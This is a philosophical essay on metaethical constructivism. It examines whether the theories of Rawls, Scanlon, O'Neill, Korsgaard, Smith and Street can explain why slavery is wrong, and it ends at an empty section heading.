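Rawls took fair gambling as his model. If people gamble voluntarily and nobody cheats, any distribution of money that results is fair, and there is no separate standard for who ought to have won. Rawls called this *pure procedural justice*, and he looked for a procedure that would make whatever basic rules it produced for a society fair in the same way.

In his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls imagines people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where none of them knows whether she will be rich or poor, or what religion she will hold. They are rational in the narrow sense that economists use, and they take no interest in one another's interests. Their ignorance makes up for this lack of sympathy, because someone who might turn out to be a slave has a selfish reason to rule out slavery. She might still take the risk if only one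 person in a thousand would be a slave, so Rawls also has to say how cautious the choosers are.

In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), Rawls presented this theory as a form of constructivism with roots in Kant. The choosers represent free and equal persons, the veil makes the conditions fair, and the principles of justice are whatever they would choose, with no prior facts about justice for them to get right. Rawls also had a practical motive, which was that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought opponents in a political dispute who each claim to have the one true view end up accusing each other of being blind to it.

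Philosophers disagree about how literally to take the imaginary choice. *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* defends the reading on which the procedure determines the moral facts. Street treats the choice as a way to work out what follows from valuing freedom and equality, as liberal democrats already do. Her reading makes it easier to answer Ronald Dworkin's complaint that a hypothetical contract can't bind anyone because "it is no contract at all". Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, replies that Rawls uses the imagined agreement to spell out how we must treat people if they are free and equal, not to hold us to an imaginary promise. But a slaveholder who denies that people are free and equal can reject those requirements.

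Rawls later narrowed his aims. In *Justice As Fairness*, an article from 1985, he hoped for an "overlapping consensus" among the opposing religious and philosophical doctrines likely to persist in a democracy. A theory resting on Kant's idea of autonomy would be one more doctrine for people to disagree about. Forst notes in an essay on Rawls's *Political Liberalism* that by that book Rawls no longer presented the choice behind the veil as an interpretation of Kant's idea. A Catholic and an atheist can support the same constitution for different reasons, and so can a realist who thinks slavery would be wrong whatever anyone agreed to. But the later theory doesn't explain what makes slavery wrong, because its supporters are supposed to be free to disagree about that.

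### Scanlon's test

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon does try to explain wrongness, and he does it without a veil. His test is roughly this:

> An act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement.

Scanlon asks what people *could reasonably* reject, not what they would reject. So a stubborn slaveholder can't block a principle by refusing every proposal, and Scanlon doesn't have to predict, as Smith did, that all rational people would want the same things.

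Suikkanen (2017), in *Contractualism as Restricted Constructivism*, explains how the comparison could work. The comparison starts with the lives people would lead in a world where nearly everyone has internalised some set of principles. Some features of a life are burdens, meaning they give a person reason not to want to live it. Scanlon's examples include bodily injury, having no control over what happens to you, and being unable to have family and friends. The person with the most burdensome life can reasonably reject the principles if some alternative would leave nobody as badly off as she is.

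| | If the principles permit slavery | If they forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| **The worker** | An owner can beat her, sell her children and decide how she spends every day | She can keep her family and choose her work |
| **The landowner** | He keeps the profits of unpaid labour | He has to pay his workers and may lose the estate |

The landowner has a complaint, but losing an estate is a lighter burden than being someone's property. The number of landowners makes no difference, because Suikkanen's version compares individual lives without adding burdens together. Railton's standard does count numbers, so if ten thousand people each gained a little from one woman's slavery, their gains might add up to more than her loss. She could still reject the arrangement on Scanlon's test.

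Other cases are harder. The dying man whose daughter might lie to him about his son has reason to want comfort, but also reason not to want her to deceive him. Scanlon has no formula for weighing these reasons. He accepts that people will disagree about such cases, but denies that all their answers are equally good.

Philip Pettit and Simon Blackburn object that the agreement is redundant. If someone can reject a principle because it leads to vast inequalities of wealth, as in Blackburn's example, why not just say that the inequalities make it wrong? Southwood replies that they confuse what makes something wrong with what being wrong consists in. A tackle may be a foul because the defender kicked the striker's ankle, but to explain what a foul *is* we have to mention the rules. Similarly, Scanlon can say that slavery is wrong because of what it does to people, and that its being wrong consists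 in its violating principles nobody could reasonably reject.

This is a good answer to the charge of redundancy. But Southwood raises a different objection, that theories like Scanlon's presuppose moral considerations in determining which reasons count and how much each one weighs. A landowner might say that living among equals is a heavy burden for a man of his rank. Scanlon will give that little weight, and it is hard to explain why without already thinking that rank doesn't excuse owning people.

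### Reasons that nobody constructs

Russell, reviewing Scanlon's *Being Realistic About Reasons*, reports that Scanlon believes in truths about reasons that are independent of us and that we can't reduce to any other kind of truth. So Scanlon doesn't claim that agreement creates the enslaved woman's reason to want to stay with her children. Agreement comes in only at the next step, when we compare people's reasons for rejecting principles.

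This makes Scanlon a *restricted* constructivist, who builds some normative truths out of others. A *thoroughgoing* constructivist, such as Korsgaard or Street, tries to build all truths about reasons. Berker adds in a Harvard handout that a restricted constructivist must start from correct judgements. If we started from the false judgement that a mother has no reason to mind losing her children, the test might permit a slave owner to sell them.

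Scanlon's theory is hard to classify in the dispute over attitude-dependence. Its account of wrongness refers to what people could reasonably reject, but whether a rejection is reasonable depends on reasons that hold whatever anyone endorses. On this view, approving of slavery could not make it permissible unless the approval changed those reasons.

Scanlon thinks the thoroughgoing project can't succeed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

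1. A procedure can determine the truths in some domain only if we can carry it out without relying on judgements from that domain.
2. To reach conclusions about reasons, we have to rely on judgements about reasons.
3. So no procedure determines all the truths about reasons.

*Constructivism in Practical Philosophy*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection that includes an essay by Scanlon, explains the reasoning behind the first premise. It makes sense to say that a judgement is true because the procedure produces it only if the procedure is independent in this way.

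Russell discusses an example in which you are considering the principle that only your own pleasure and pain give you reasons. You notice that you would have a reason to relieve a child's suffering if you easily could, so you give up the principle. This is good reasoning if you really do have that reason. But if the outcome of your reasoning is what gives you that reason, you relied on it before you had it.

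A thoroughgoing constructivist can deny the second premise and use only formal rules, such as the rule that people must take the necessary means to their ends. Southwood describes a different kind of bootstrapping that this view risks. Suppose I intend to kill you and believe that the only way is to put arsenic in your coffee. Given my plan, rationality may require me to intend to use the arsenic, but I don't seem to have any reason to use it. If reasons came from formal rules alone, I could give myself reasons to do terrible things just by forming terrible intentions. Korsgaard tries to prevent this by counting a moral requirement among the rules of rationality, while Street accepts that an immoral person's values can give him such reasons. Southwood finds neither response convincing. In *Can there be a global, interesting, coherent constructivism about practical reason?*, Enoch also suspects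 that no constructivism about all of practical reason can be both coherent and interestingly constructivist.

### The Euthyphro dilemma

The question from Plato's *Euthyphro* was originally about the gods: do they love what is pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it? If they have no reason for loving it, they could as easily have loved cruelty. If they have a good reason, that reason seems to explain its piety without them. In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Shafer-Landau presents constructivists with a similar choice:

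1. The conditions under which people choose principles either include moral constraints or they don't.
2. Without moral constraints, the people may choose monstrous principles.
3. With moral constraints, the procedure relies on moral standards that it didn't construct.
4. So either morality could turn out to be monstrous, or some moral facts don't come from the procedure.

Kawall, reviewing the book, points out that ideal observer theorists also face this choice when they decide whether to make the observers benevolent and honest. Enoch asked what could justify correcting attitudes at all. The problem here is that a *moral* justification assumes part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

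Some contract theories impose no moral constraints and assume that the contractors know their own positions and care only about their own advantage. David Gauthier's theory is the leading attempt to derive morality from this kind of rationality. He holds that moral principles are those that it would be instrumentally rational for each individual to dispose himself to follow. Like the appeal to an arbitrator, his theory offers no protection to people whom others can easily enslave.

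Rawls can avoid that result because the veil stops anyone from bargaining from strength. But he chose the veil because it is fair. In *Rawls*, Bird-Pollan (2009) argues that Rawls relies on Kant's view that rationality commits us to treating one another with respect, without attempting Kant's proof of it.

Moral constraints that the procedure doesn't construct might still depend on attitudes in some other way, so Shafer-Landau is too quick to treat them as a victory for realism. Fairness could be a constraint on us because we value it, as Street's reading of Rawls suggests. But a slaveholding society doesn't value the fair treatment of slaves, so a procedure built on its values might permit slavery. So a constructivist who uses moral constraints can avoid realism only by risking relativism, unless she can show that everyone is somehow committed to the same constraints.

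### Rational constraints instead of moral ones

The test can avoid presupposing that slavery is wrong if it uses only non-moral constraints that still rule slavery out. Scanlon's constraints are candidates. It isn't a moral claim that an enslaved woman has reason to want to stay with her children, or that staying with them matters more to her life than an estate does to the slaveholder's.

It is harder to explain, without appealing to morality, why the landowner must justify his principles to *her*. Suikkanen lists some reasons a contractualist can give. By following principles that others couldn't reasonably reject, we show that we recognise them as people who can assess reasons for themselves, and we can stand by what we have done. A contented slaveholder may not care about this. Scanlon can say that the slaveholder has a reason to care anyway, since reasons don't depend on what people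 care about. But this reply relies on an attitude-independent reason, which favours realism.

### O'Neill's circular defence of reasoning

Onora O'Neill, another philosopher who follows Kant, assumes less. She starts from the premise that human beings are limited, vulnerable and dependent on each other, and that neither instinct nor providence coordinates what they do. She doesn't imagine ideally rational contractors or assume that people are entitled to respect. To reason together, people must rely on principles that others can follow too. She argues that a group of agents can't coherently adopt a principle that would destroy the agency of some of its members, and that this rules out harming, coercing and deceiving people.

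O'Neill admits that her defence of these standards is circular. If the standards are fundamental to all reasoning, any defence must use them, because a defence that didn't would have to rely on something more fundamental. This seems right as far as it goes. We can't defend logic without using logic either, and few people think that makes logic arbitrary.

The circularity is more worrying when the standard has moral consequences. Enslaved people can understand the principle "the strong may own the weak", but they can't act on it while they are enslaved, which is why O'Neill rejects it. The slaveholder may reply that he offers reasons only to other slaveholders, who can all act on it. O'Neill can point out that the slaveholder depends on the people he owns and talks to them every day, but he will say that he gives them orders, not reasons. To show that he is reasoning badly, and not just treating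 them badly, O'Neill needs an argument that he owes them reasons, and his dependence on them isn't enough to establish that.

### Constructing only part of morality

Another response is to admit that some things are not constructed and to construct the rest. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, finds this strategy among natural law theorists who held that some things are good independently of anyone's will, even God's, but that an obligation exists only if an act of will creates it.

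Suikkanen defends a modern version and uses Shafer-Landau's kind of dilemma only against thoroughgoing constructivism. He begins with a case from 2012, when six men in Delhi raped a young woman, who died of her injuries. We know that they had sufficient reason not to do it, and we know this better than any philosophical theory. They would still have had that reason if their attitudes and their society's conventions had been different. A constructivist about reasons could design the procedure to rule out any other result, but then she has assumed the fact she wanted to explain. If she describes the procedure in neutral terms, some coherent set of desires will give the wrong result.

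Suikkanen constructs wrongness from people's reasons but takes the reasons themselves as given. On his view, "slavery is wrong" is true because the available information about people's reasons justifies us in asserting it, and would continue to do so however much more we investigated. A realist would say that a claim could pass this test and still be false. On Suikkanen's theory, wrongness doesn't change with opinion because the reasons it depends on don't. This protects him from monstrous results, but he doesn't explain facts about reasons by what people endorse, and those are the hardest normative facts to explain that way.

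### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls had a different answer to the worry that he had chosen his constraints to suit the result. In his method of *reflective equilibrium*, we start with the moral judgements we are most confident of, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever seems less secure when the two conflict. We may adopt the veil of ignorance because it fits our conviction that slavery is unjust, and then change our minds about inheritance because of what the veil implies. Every judgement is open to revision, including our choice of constraints.

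This method could justify us in *believing* that the constraints are right. But realists use it too, including Scanlon, who is a realist about reasons, and using it doesn't settle what makes the constraints true. Russell points out that justified starting points and careful inferences can still lead to a false conclusion. If reaching equilibrium made a view true, a slaveholder whose beliefs all fitted together would be right about slavery. If reaching equilibrium is only evidence that a view is true, the view's truth must consist in something else.

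Walden proposes a procedure that never ends, so that what is right always goes beyond what people have concluded so far. He thinks this makes moral truth neither a product of our attitudes nor independent of them. An endless procedure allows for everyone to be mistaken at any given time. But it could lead people to accept slavery as well as to reject it, so its rules need justification too.

The dilemma does different amounts of damage to these accounts:

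| Account | What it takes as given | Effect of the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining for advantage** | Self-interest and bargaining power | Defeats it as an account of morality, since the strong may enslave the weak |
| **Rawls in 1980, read as explaining all moral truth** | Free and equal persons, fair conditions | Defeats it, because the procedure doesn't construct fairness |
| **Rawls's later political theory** | Values that citizens of a democracy share | Little, because the theory leaves open what makes those values correct |
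| **Scanlon's test** | Truths about reasons | Limits it to wrongness, and perhaps further if "reasonable" is already a moral word |
| **Thoroughgoing constructivism** | Rules of rationality or valuing | Depends on whether those rules rule out slavery |

### Who is outside the agreement

Infants and animals can't propose principles or reject them. Colin McGinn says that causing them unnecessary pain is wrong because pain is bad, not because they could reasonably object. Southwood thinks McGinn has made the same mistake as Pettit and Blackburn, since Scanlon can agree that the pain makes the act wrong.

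If wrongness consists in violating principles that no one could reasonably reject, we need to know who counts as "someone", and whether a dog does. If a dog doesn't count, then hurting it for fun is wrong only if some person could object, and a dog that nobody cares about may have no protection. An infant who will grow up is easier to include, because the adult she becomes can complain about how people treated her, but this reason doesn't apply to an infant who will die within a year.

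A contractualist could appoint trustees to object on behalf of those who can't, but she would then have to decide who should get a trustee. Presumably a dog should and a tomato plant shouldn't, because the dog can suffer. That is a judgement about which beings matter morally, and she has to make it before the agreement begins. Alternatively, she could restrict the theory to what people owe each other and say that cruelty to animals is wrong in some other way. This is consistent with Scanlon's modest aims, but some other theory then has to explain one of the clearest examples of wrongdoing.

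The question of who takes part in the agreement also arises about people. Enslaved people can give and understand reasons as well as their owners can, so an owner who accepts that ability as the qualification for taking part has no excuse for leaving them out. But he may prefer a different qualification, such as belonging to his own community. The contractors can't settle which qualification to use by agreement, because we have to know who they are before we can ask what they would agree to.

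## Deriving morality from what every agent must value

Some philosophers influenced by Kant look for values that a person has to accept in order to act at all. They start from action because no one can avoid it. A slaveholder can refuse to make an agreement with the people he owns, but even staying in bed all day is something he chooses to do. If respect for other people were one of these values, morality would be the same for everyone and would bind even people who claim not to care about it. It would still depend on the attitudes of agents, because it would come from what they are committed to valuing.

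### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard, who thinks realists can't explain why moral facts bind anyone, gave the best-known argument of this kind in a 1986 paper and a later book. It goes roughly like this:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. Someone who has stepped back can act only if she takes something to be a reason.
3. What she takes to be a reason depends on a description under which she values herself, such as being a friend or a doctor.
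4. She needs such descriptions because she is a human being, a creature that can't act without them. So if she treats any of them as a source of reasons, she is committed to valuing her own humanity.
5. Reasons are by nature shareable, so she must value humanity in other people too.

By "humanity" Korsgaard means the capacity to choose one's ends for reasons, and not membership of a species.

Korsgaard illustrates the first two steps with a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a newer, valid will among his papers that leaves everything to a nephew who will waste it. She would hate herself for destroying this will, but she thinks people have such feelings only because dishonesty usually does harm, and here it would do good. She asks whether her feeling is a reason to keep the will and decides it isn't. But she can then ask the same question about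 her wish to do good. According to Korsgaard, she can go on asking until she finds something she endorses.

A realist can accept both steps and say that the lawyer is trying to find out which considerations really are reasons, regardless of what she endorses. The steps also show only that people who reflect must *believe* there are reasons, not that there are any. Korsgaard partly accepts this, since she concludes that humanity has value if there are any reasons at all.

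Korsgaard calls the descriptions in the third step *practical identities*. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they mean that the act would destroy something they value in themselves, and she thinks obligations come from this. But practical identities don't yet give us morality. A knight whose identity is his reputation may feel obliged to fight a duel over an insult, and another man may think of himself only as the steward of his own interests. Korsgaard admits that this leaves some relativism in her theory, which the last two steps are supposed to limit.

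### Whether I must value my own humanity

The fourth step looks like a fallacy. Even if nothing would matter without creatures who choose their ends, it doesn't follow that those creatures matter. A vaccine is valuable only because there is a disease, but that doesn't make the disease valuable. If everything that value depends on had to be valuable, the oxygen that keeps people alive to value things would have to be valuable too.

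Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, replies that she doesn't need the general claim that a condition of all value must itself be valuable. She now relies on the idea that valuing a person means treating what that person chooses or cares about as worth pursuing. You might take trouble over a friend's stamp collection because it matters to him. If you take trouble over your own collection just because it matters to you, you are valuing yourself in the same way.

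This reply avoids the problem with the vaccine, because using a vaccine isn't a way of valuing the disease. But it covers only ends that people pursue just because they care about them. A woman who spends her life looking for a malaria cure will probably say that the cure matters because of the children it would save, and would matter even if she had no interest in it. Korsgaard can answer that the children's lives, too, have value only because someone values them, but then she has to reject realism before the argument starts. "Valuing yourself" may also amount to little more than taking your own aims seriously, which a slaveholder does without having any opinion about the value of rational choice.

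Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, discusses two related objections to Korsgaard. Andrea Sangiovanni argues that an account of what valuing consists in doesn't tell us why anything is good, so Korsgaard still has to explain why rationality is valuable. Paul Guyer denies that anyone can derive an objective value from a commitment. If you tell people they must value humanity to be agents, they can ask why they should care about being agents. Either such questions go on forever, or we have to treat the value of rational agency as basic, as a realist might. Erkan thinks Korsgaard's approach can survive these objections if we understand autonomy as partly a matter of our relations with others.

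### From my humanity to yours

Suppose the slaveholder must value his own humanity. He can accept that the people he owns must value theirs, and conclude only that they have a reason to escape and he has a reason to stop them. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone can't require him to value their humanity as well.

Korsgaard responds by comparing reasons with meanings. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to share, because its speaker could not distinguish using a word correctly from merely seeming to. Korsgaard thinks reasons cannot be private in this way either, since it must be possible to be wrong about them too. Suppose a student asks whether you are free to talk, you say you have a letter to finish, and you settle on three o'clock tomorrow. Korsgaard thinks it is natural to see this as two people reasoning together rather than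 comparing the results of private calculations.

She also thinks that we can't hear another person's plea as mere noise, any more than we can hear our own language as mere noise. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it, you realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor obliged to stop. She says that in thinking this, you acknowledge that you are obliged to stop too.

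These examples show that people can share reasons and often do, but not that they must. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to let him. De Maagt (2018), in *Korsgaard's Other Argument for Interpersonal Morality*, also thinks the argument from shared reasons fails, and examines another of Korsgaard's arguments, which is based on the idea that being an agent is *sufficient* for having the value one claims for oneself. This argument is more promising, but de Maagt concludes that Korsgaard's version doesn't establish a universal morality either, though other Kantians might do better.

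In her 2021 essay, Korsgaard compares humanity to citizenship. You can treasure your own intelligence, and avoid drugs that would damage it, without caring about anyone else's. But if you say you have the right to vote because you are a citizen, you can't deny that right to another citizen. She thinks we claim a similar standing when we treat our own ends as worth pursuing, and that we claim it because we can choose our ends for reasons. Enslaved people can also choose their ends for reasons, so on her view a slaveholder can't deny them the same standing.

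This is a good reply to a slaveholder who claims such a standing, but he might not claim it. He can try to keep his estate as a runner tries to win a race, without thinking that anyone ought to let him. If he does claim a special standing, he may say he has it as a landowner and not as a human being. Korsgaard would then need the fourth step to show that his standing as a landowner depends on his humanity.

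Korsgaard's approach covers animals, which contractualists have trouble including. She points out that people mostly choose things that are good for them, such as food and freedom from pain, and treat these as worth having. She concludes that people value themselves not only as rational choosers but also as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and dogs are such creatures too. But if I can value my own good without valuing yours, I can presumably also value it without valuing a dog's.

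### Cohen's Mafioso

G. A. Cohen objected that practical identities can require terrible things. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to kill someone, he couldn't live with himself if he refused. So by the third step of Korsgaard's argument, he seems to have an obligation to kill.

Korsgaard answers that the Mafioso hasn't reflected enough. If he asked why being a Mafioso should give him reasons, he would find that it does so only because he is a human being who needs some identity. He would then have to value humanity in his victims as well. *Deep Reflection*, a defence of Korsgaard, argues that Cohen neglects how inadequate reflection contributes to immoral action. It also argues that David Velleman, who thinks Korsgaard's view concedes something to the Mafioso, confuses her view with his own theory of agency.

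If the last two steps are sound, the Mafioso has reflected too little, and further thought would show him his mistake. Otherwise, he could reflect as much as possible and still stay in the Mafia. Korsgaard also allows that the obligations of a narrow identity may persist when someone recognises a wider one, and that the two sets of obligations can conflict. So the Mafioso might have both an obligation to kill and an obligation not to, and she doesn't say how to settle such conflicts.

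### Standards that come from what a thing is

In her later work, Korsgaard relies more on the nature of action. This makes her a leading defender of constitutivism, the attempt to derive binding norms from what it is to be an agent.

The usual comparison is with a house. A house is for sheltering people, so a good one keeps out the rain. Nobody has to discover a separate fact that houses ought to do this. A builder who asks why his house should shelter anyone doesn't understand what a house is.

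According to Korsgaard, agents also have standards of this kind, but unlike houses, agents make themselves what they are by following their standards. An agent has to be able to bring things about, so she must take the necessary means to her ends. She herself, and not just some impulse in her, also has to bring them about, so she must govern herself by a principle. Korsgaard identifies this second requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws.

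Yet Korsgaard herself has pointed out that acting on a law needn't be moral. An egoist, for example, follows a law that covers all of his own interests. A law is moral only if it covers every rational being, so to derive morality from agency, she still needs something like the last two steps of her earlier argument.

Velleman instead uses constitutivism to explain how some reasons could apply to everybody even if, as he and Williams think, a person's reasons depend on his motives. He looks for a motive that all agents share and finds it in the desire to understand oneself, which leads people to do what makes sense to them. He is much less confident than Korsgaard that morality follows from this.

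### Agents and shmagents

Enoch attacked the whole strategy in a 2006 article and answered his critics in *Shmagency Revisited*, a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). Chess players have to care about the rules of chess, but someone who moves the pieces around because she likes how they look doesn't have to. If you tell her that she isn't really playing chess, she can ask why that matters.

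A slaveholder might say the same about agency. If you convince him that respect for others is part of being an agent, he can reply that he is happy to be a *shmagent*, a being as much like an agent as possible but without the aims that define agency, and ask why he should care whether what he does counts as action. There may be some further reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, but that reason wouldn't come from the nature of agency, so constitutivists couldn't claim to have explained all reasons.

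Luca Ferrero and Velleman reply that nobody can give up agency the way they can give up chess, because deciding to give it up would itself be an exercise of agency. Asking "Why should I be an agent?" is also asking for a reason, which only agents do. Ferrero concludes that the shmagent cannot make his challenge from outside agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Silverstein also thinks that the question can arise only within agency, so nobody needs a reason to be an agent.

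Enoch accepts that we can't escape agency but denies that this gives its aims any authority. He compares this to his own grudging patriotism. He thinks patriotism is unjustified and has tried to give it up, but his national anthem still moves him and he still cares how his country does at tennis. His inability to stop caring doesn't show that he should care. Velleman says that whether we should care is moot if we can't stop, but the question can still have an answer even if the answer has no practical use.

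Enoch also thinks the shmagent's objection can be good even if the shmagent has no coherent position from which to raise it. A philosopher who publishes a paper arguing that philosophers should write only books is being inconsistent, but if her arguments are good, other philosophers still have a reason to stop writing papers. Similarly, people who believe in reasons need to know whether the aims of agency provide any, even if no shmagent could exist to raise the question.

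Velleman also replies that the shmagent's question is incomplete. "How can I play well?" has no answer until you say which game you mean, and Velleman thinks a request for reasons likewise makes sense only within some framework of aims. Within agency, he says, the question has an answer, because it makes sense to try to make sense of oneself. Enoch doesn't object to a basic standard supporting itself in this way. But he points out that "Why should I care about understanding myself?" sounds complete, unlike "How can I play well?", and he thinks Velleman has to show that it isn't.

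Enoch seems right that being stuck with an aim doesn't give anyone a reason to pursue it. His objection is less effective against someone who claims that having a reason *just is* having a certain relation to the aims of agency, as a believer might claim that having a duty just is being commanded by God. Enoch mentions this reply and doesn't claim to refute it. Silverstein later took a similar approach, arguing that constitutivists need to explain what reasons are in a way that connects them with sound practical reasoning. Ferrero argued in 2019 that the appeal to inescapability is better for defending agency against challenges than for supporting morality.

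Even if constitutivists can answer the shmagency objection, they haven't yet shown that slavery is wrong. Most slaveholders would have accepted that they were agents. They made plans, kept accounts and understood their own motives well enough, so a constitutivist has to show that agency requires more than these abilities. Enoch observes that the more we build into the idea of agency, the harder it is to believe that everyone who acts meets all the requirements, but if we build in too little, we can't derive many norms from it.

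### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith used to predict that all fully rational people would want the same things. He now tries to show that some desires belong to the nature of an ideal agent. On his account, an agent, like a clock, has a function, which is to find out about the world and satisfy its desires. An ideal agent does both as well as possible. Your reasons to act depend on what your ideal counterpart would want you to do.

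These two abilities can interfere with each other. For example, a mother who badly wants her son to be innocent may talk herself into believing it. Smith thinks an ideal agent would want to prevent this, so she would want not to interfere with her own use of her rational abilities, and to help herself keep them. She would want this for her future self too. Smith extends both desires to other people, so every ideal agent would want to help others have and use their rational abilities, and not to interfere with that use. Few things interfere with a person's use of her abilities as much as slavery, so everyone would have a reason not to own slaves.

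Smith has an advantage over Korsgaard because he doesn't have to claim that an actual slaveholder already values other people's humanity without realising it. But he has just as much trouble showing why an agent must care about other people as well as herself. A clock could keep perfect time while breaking every other clock in the shop. Similarly, an agent usually needs her future self to finish what she starts, but if she is powerful enough, she may need very little from strangers.

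Michael Bukoski published *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* in 2016, and Smith has continued to develop the theory since. Like other theories that appeal to idealised people, his may be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists resistance to conflict with others among the features of Smith's ideal agent. If Smith includes this from the start, it isn't surprising that ideal agents are considerate. A slaveholder can ask why an ideal agent couldn't simply win her conflicts. He can also raise Enoch's question again by asking why he should care what an ideal agent would want.

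### How anyone could act badly

If a norm defines action, it is hard to see how anyone could break it. In chess, moving a rook diagonally doesn't count as a move at all, so it can't be a bad one. If respect for other people were part of action in the same way, a man who sold a child wouldn't be acting, and so couldn't be acting wrongly. Cohen and others have raised the problem that such a view threatens to make immorality and irrationality impossible.

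Korsgaard replies that to act at all, we must be trying to follow the principles of practical reason, but we may do it badly. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. Similarly, someone might try to be kind but do it so clumsily that the people she helps resent her.

But this explains incompetence better than it explains cruelty. The clumsy helper was trying to be kind, whereas a man who sells a child doesn't seem to be trying to respect her. Barbara Herman suggests that people who act badly misrepresent the norm to themselves, which is different from misapplying it. Her suggestion fits many slaveholders, who may have thought they respected everyone who was owed respect, but not someone who knows what respect requires and doesn't care.

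This approach also faces a problem about responsibility. If following the norms of agency makes someone an agent, a person who breaks them seems to be less of an agent, and his act less fully his own. Yet a man who sells a child after calmly thinking it over seems more responsible than one who does it in a panic.

Some recent work keeps Korsgaard's general approach but starts from something other than autonomy. Karl Schafer argued in 2023 that Kantians should explain rational activity in terms of understanding. Korsgaard still connects morality with freedom, and in a recent paper she argues that the best account of the moral law's foundation combines elements of both of Kant's attempts to find that foundation. Daniela Dover and Jonathan Gingerich (2024), drawing on Simone de Beauvoir, also defend an imperative to will freedom, but they base it on contingent features of what it is like to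 have a body. Such an imperative might apply to every human being without applying to every possible agent.

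## Letting moral truth vary with each coherent point of view

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that people's reasons come from their own standpoints, but she doesn't think that being an agent commits anyone to valuing humanity, or anything else in particular. On the view she calls Humean constructivism, after the philosopher David Hume, people who start from different values can have different reasons even if they make no mistakes. Her definition of a reason is roughly this:

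> X is a reason for A to do Y if and only if, and because, the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgements about reasons.

On this view, even moral reasons depend on a person's own judgements. A slaveholder has a reason to free the people he owns only if his judgements, together with the facts, support freeing them.

### How scrutiny works

Suppose Hannah, who lives in London in 1791, makes four judgements:

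1. I should serve my guests sugar.
2. I shouldn't pay for cruelty.
3. I shouldn't buy tickets to bear-baiting, because the money pays for cruelty.
4. I should make my guests feel welcome.

These judgements fit together until we add a fact that Hannah doesn't know. Enslaved people grow the sugar she buys, and overseers whip them to make them work faster. Given this, she can't both serve sugar and refuse to pay for cruelty. If she dropped her objection to cruelty, she would also lose her justification for avoiding bear-baiting. If she gives up sugar, she can still make her guests welcome with honey, so the judgement about sugar fails scrutiny.

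Hannah was mistaken even before anyone told her about the plantations. We can explain her mistake without independent moral facts, because her own values and the facts about sugar were enough to rule out serving it. Greif (2025) explains in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that Street's theory allows two kinds of mistake. People can get the facts wrong, as Hannah did, or hold a judgement that their other judgements count against. Hannah would make the second kind of mistake if she knew all about the plantations but never thought of them when she bought sugar.

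If Hannah cared only about her reputation as a hostess, the same facts might give her no reason to stop serving sugar. Street illustrates this with two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to avoid it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous. Neither organism is wrong to value what it does, since it has no other values to test that one against.

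Street also has to explain where the rules of scrutiny come from. She can't treat it as an independent truth that people ought to be consistent, because that is the kind of fact she rejects. She answers that following certain rules is part of what judging is. Suppose someone says he must get to Rome immediately, knows he can get there only by plane, and says he has no reason whatsoever to take one. On Street's view, he is failing to make a judgement about his reasons, rather than making a bad one, just as a man without children isn't a parent.

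This answer works less well for the rule that decided Hannah's case. Street thinks that when judgements conflict, the one a person holds more deeply takes priority, because it is more truly hers. Greif doubts that this rule is part of what judging is. He imagines Joe, who values his health more than smoking but reasons that, because he wants to smoke, he needn't live long. Joe may be reasoning badly, but he still values something. If he does, Street needs a further norm to explain what is wrong with his reasoning. Without that norm, Hannah could keep her sugar and drop her objection to cruelty.

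Street might reply that holding one judgement more deeply than another just means being disposed to keep it when the two conflict. But on that view, Joe's reasoning would show that he had cared more about smoking all along, and nobody could underestimate how much something mattered to them.

### Caligula

Scrutiny can correct only people whose judgements conflict with each other or with the facts. In 1999, Allan Gibbard described an imaginary man, named after the Roman emperor Caligula, whose judgements have no such conflicts. This Caligula wants other people to suffer, knows what torture is like for his victims, and has considered other ways to amuse himself. Nothing he values counts against torture. Since he makes no mistake by his own standards, Street's theory implies that he has reason to torture people.

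Street accepts that moral truth varies with each coherent point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares moral commitments to love. You might never have met the person you love, but knowing this needn't weaken your love. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to motivate us is different from any authority it has. The comparison may reassure someone who worries that her opposition to torture is an accident of her upbringing, but it doesn't give Caligula a reason to oppose it.

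Street's main defence is that people who find this conclusion shocking haven't imagined Caligula properly. If they did, she says, he would seem more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being. Hopster adds that the historical Caligula had a reputation for killing on a whim, and nothing suggests that he was well informed or reflective, so he was probably mistaken by his own standards. Hopster doubts that our intuitions about a perfectly coherent Caligula are worth much, and points out that students were reluctant to call an extraterrestrial's moral judgement wrong. But the students may have thought the extraterrestrial didn't understand the act, whereas Caligula understands torture.

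Street's defence is also more convincing when an eccentric person harms only herself. In *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Levy discusses Street's example of a woman with anorexia who values being thin above everything else, including her life. Street thinks that if long conversations showed that the woman was completely consistent and had no illusions about the facts, we might tell her, "Go for it." Many people would never say this, but the woman is at least making a choice about her own life, while Caligula is choosing for his victims.

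A worse problem for Street is that some people who do terrible things aren't strange, such as a slaveholder who loves his family, keeps his promises to other landowners and cares nothing for the people he owns. Making his values more coherent might turn him against slavery if, like Hannah, he also objected to cruelty. But it might instead make him stop granting small favours to the servants he likes.

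### Agony on future Tuesdays

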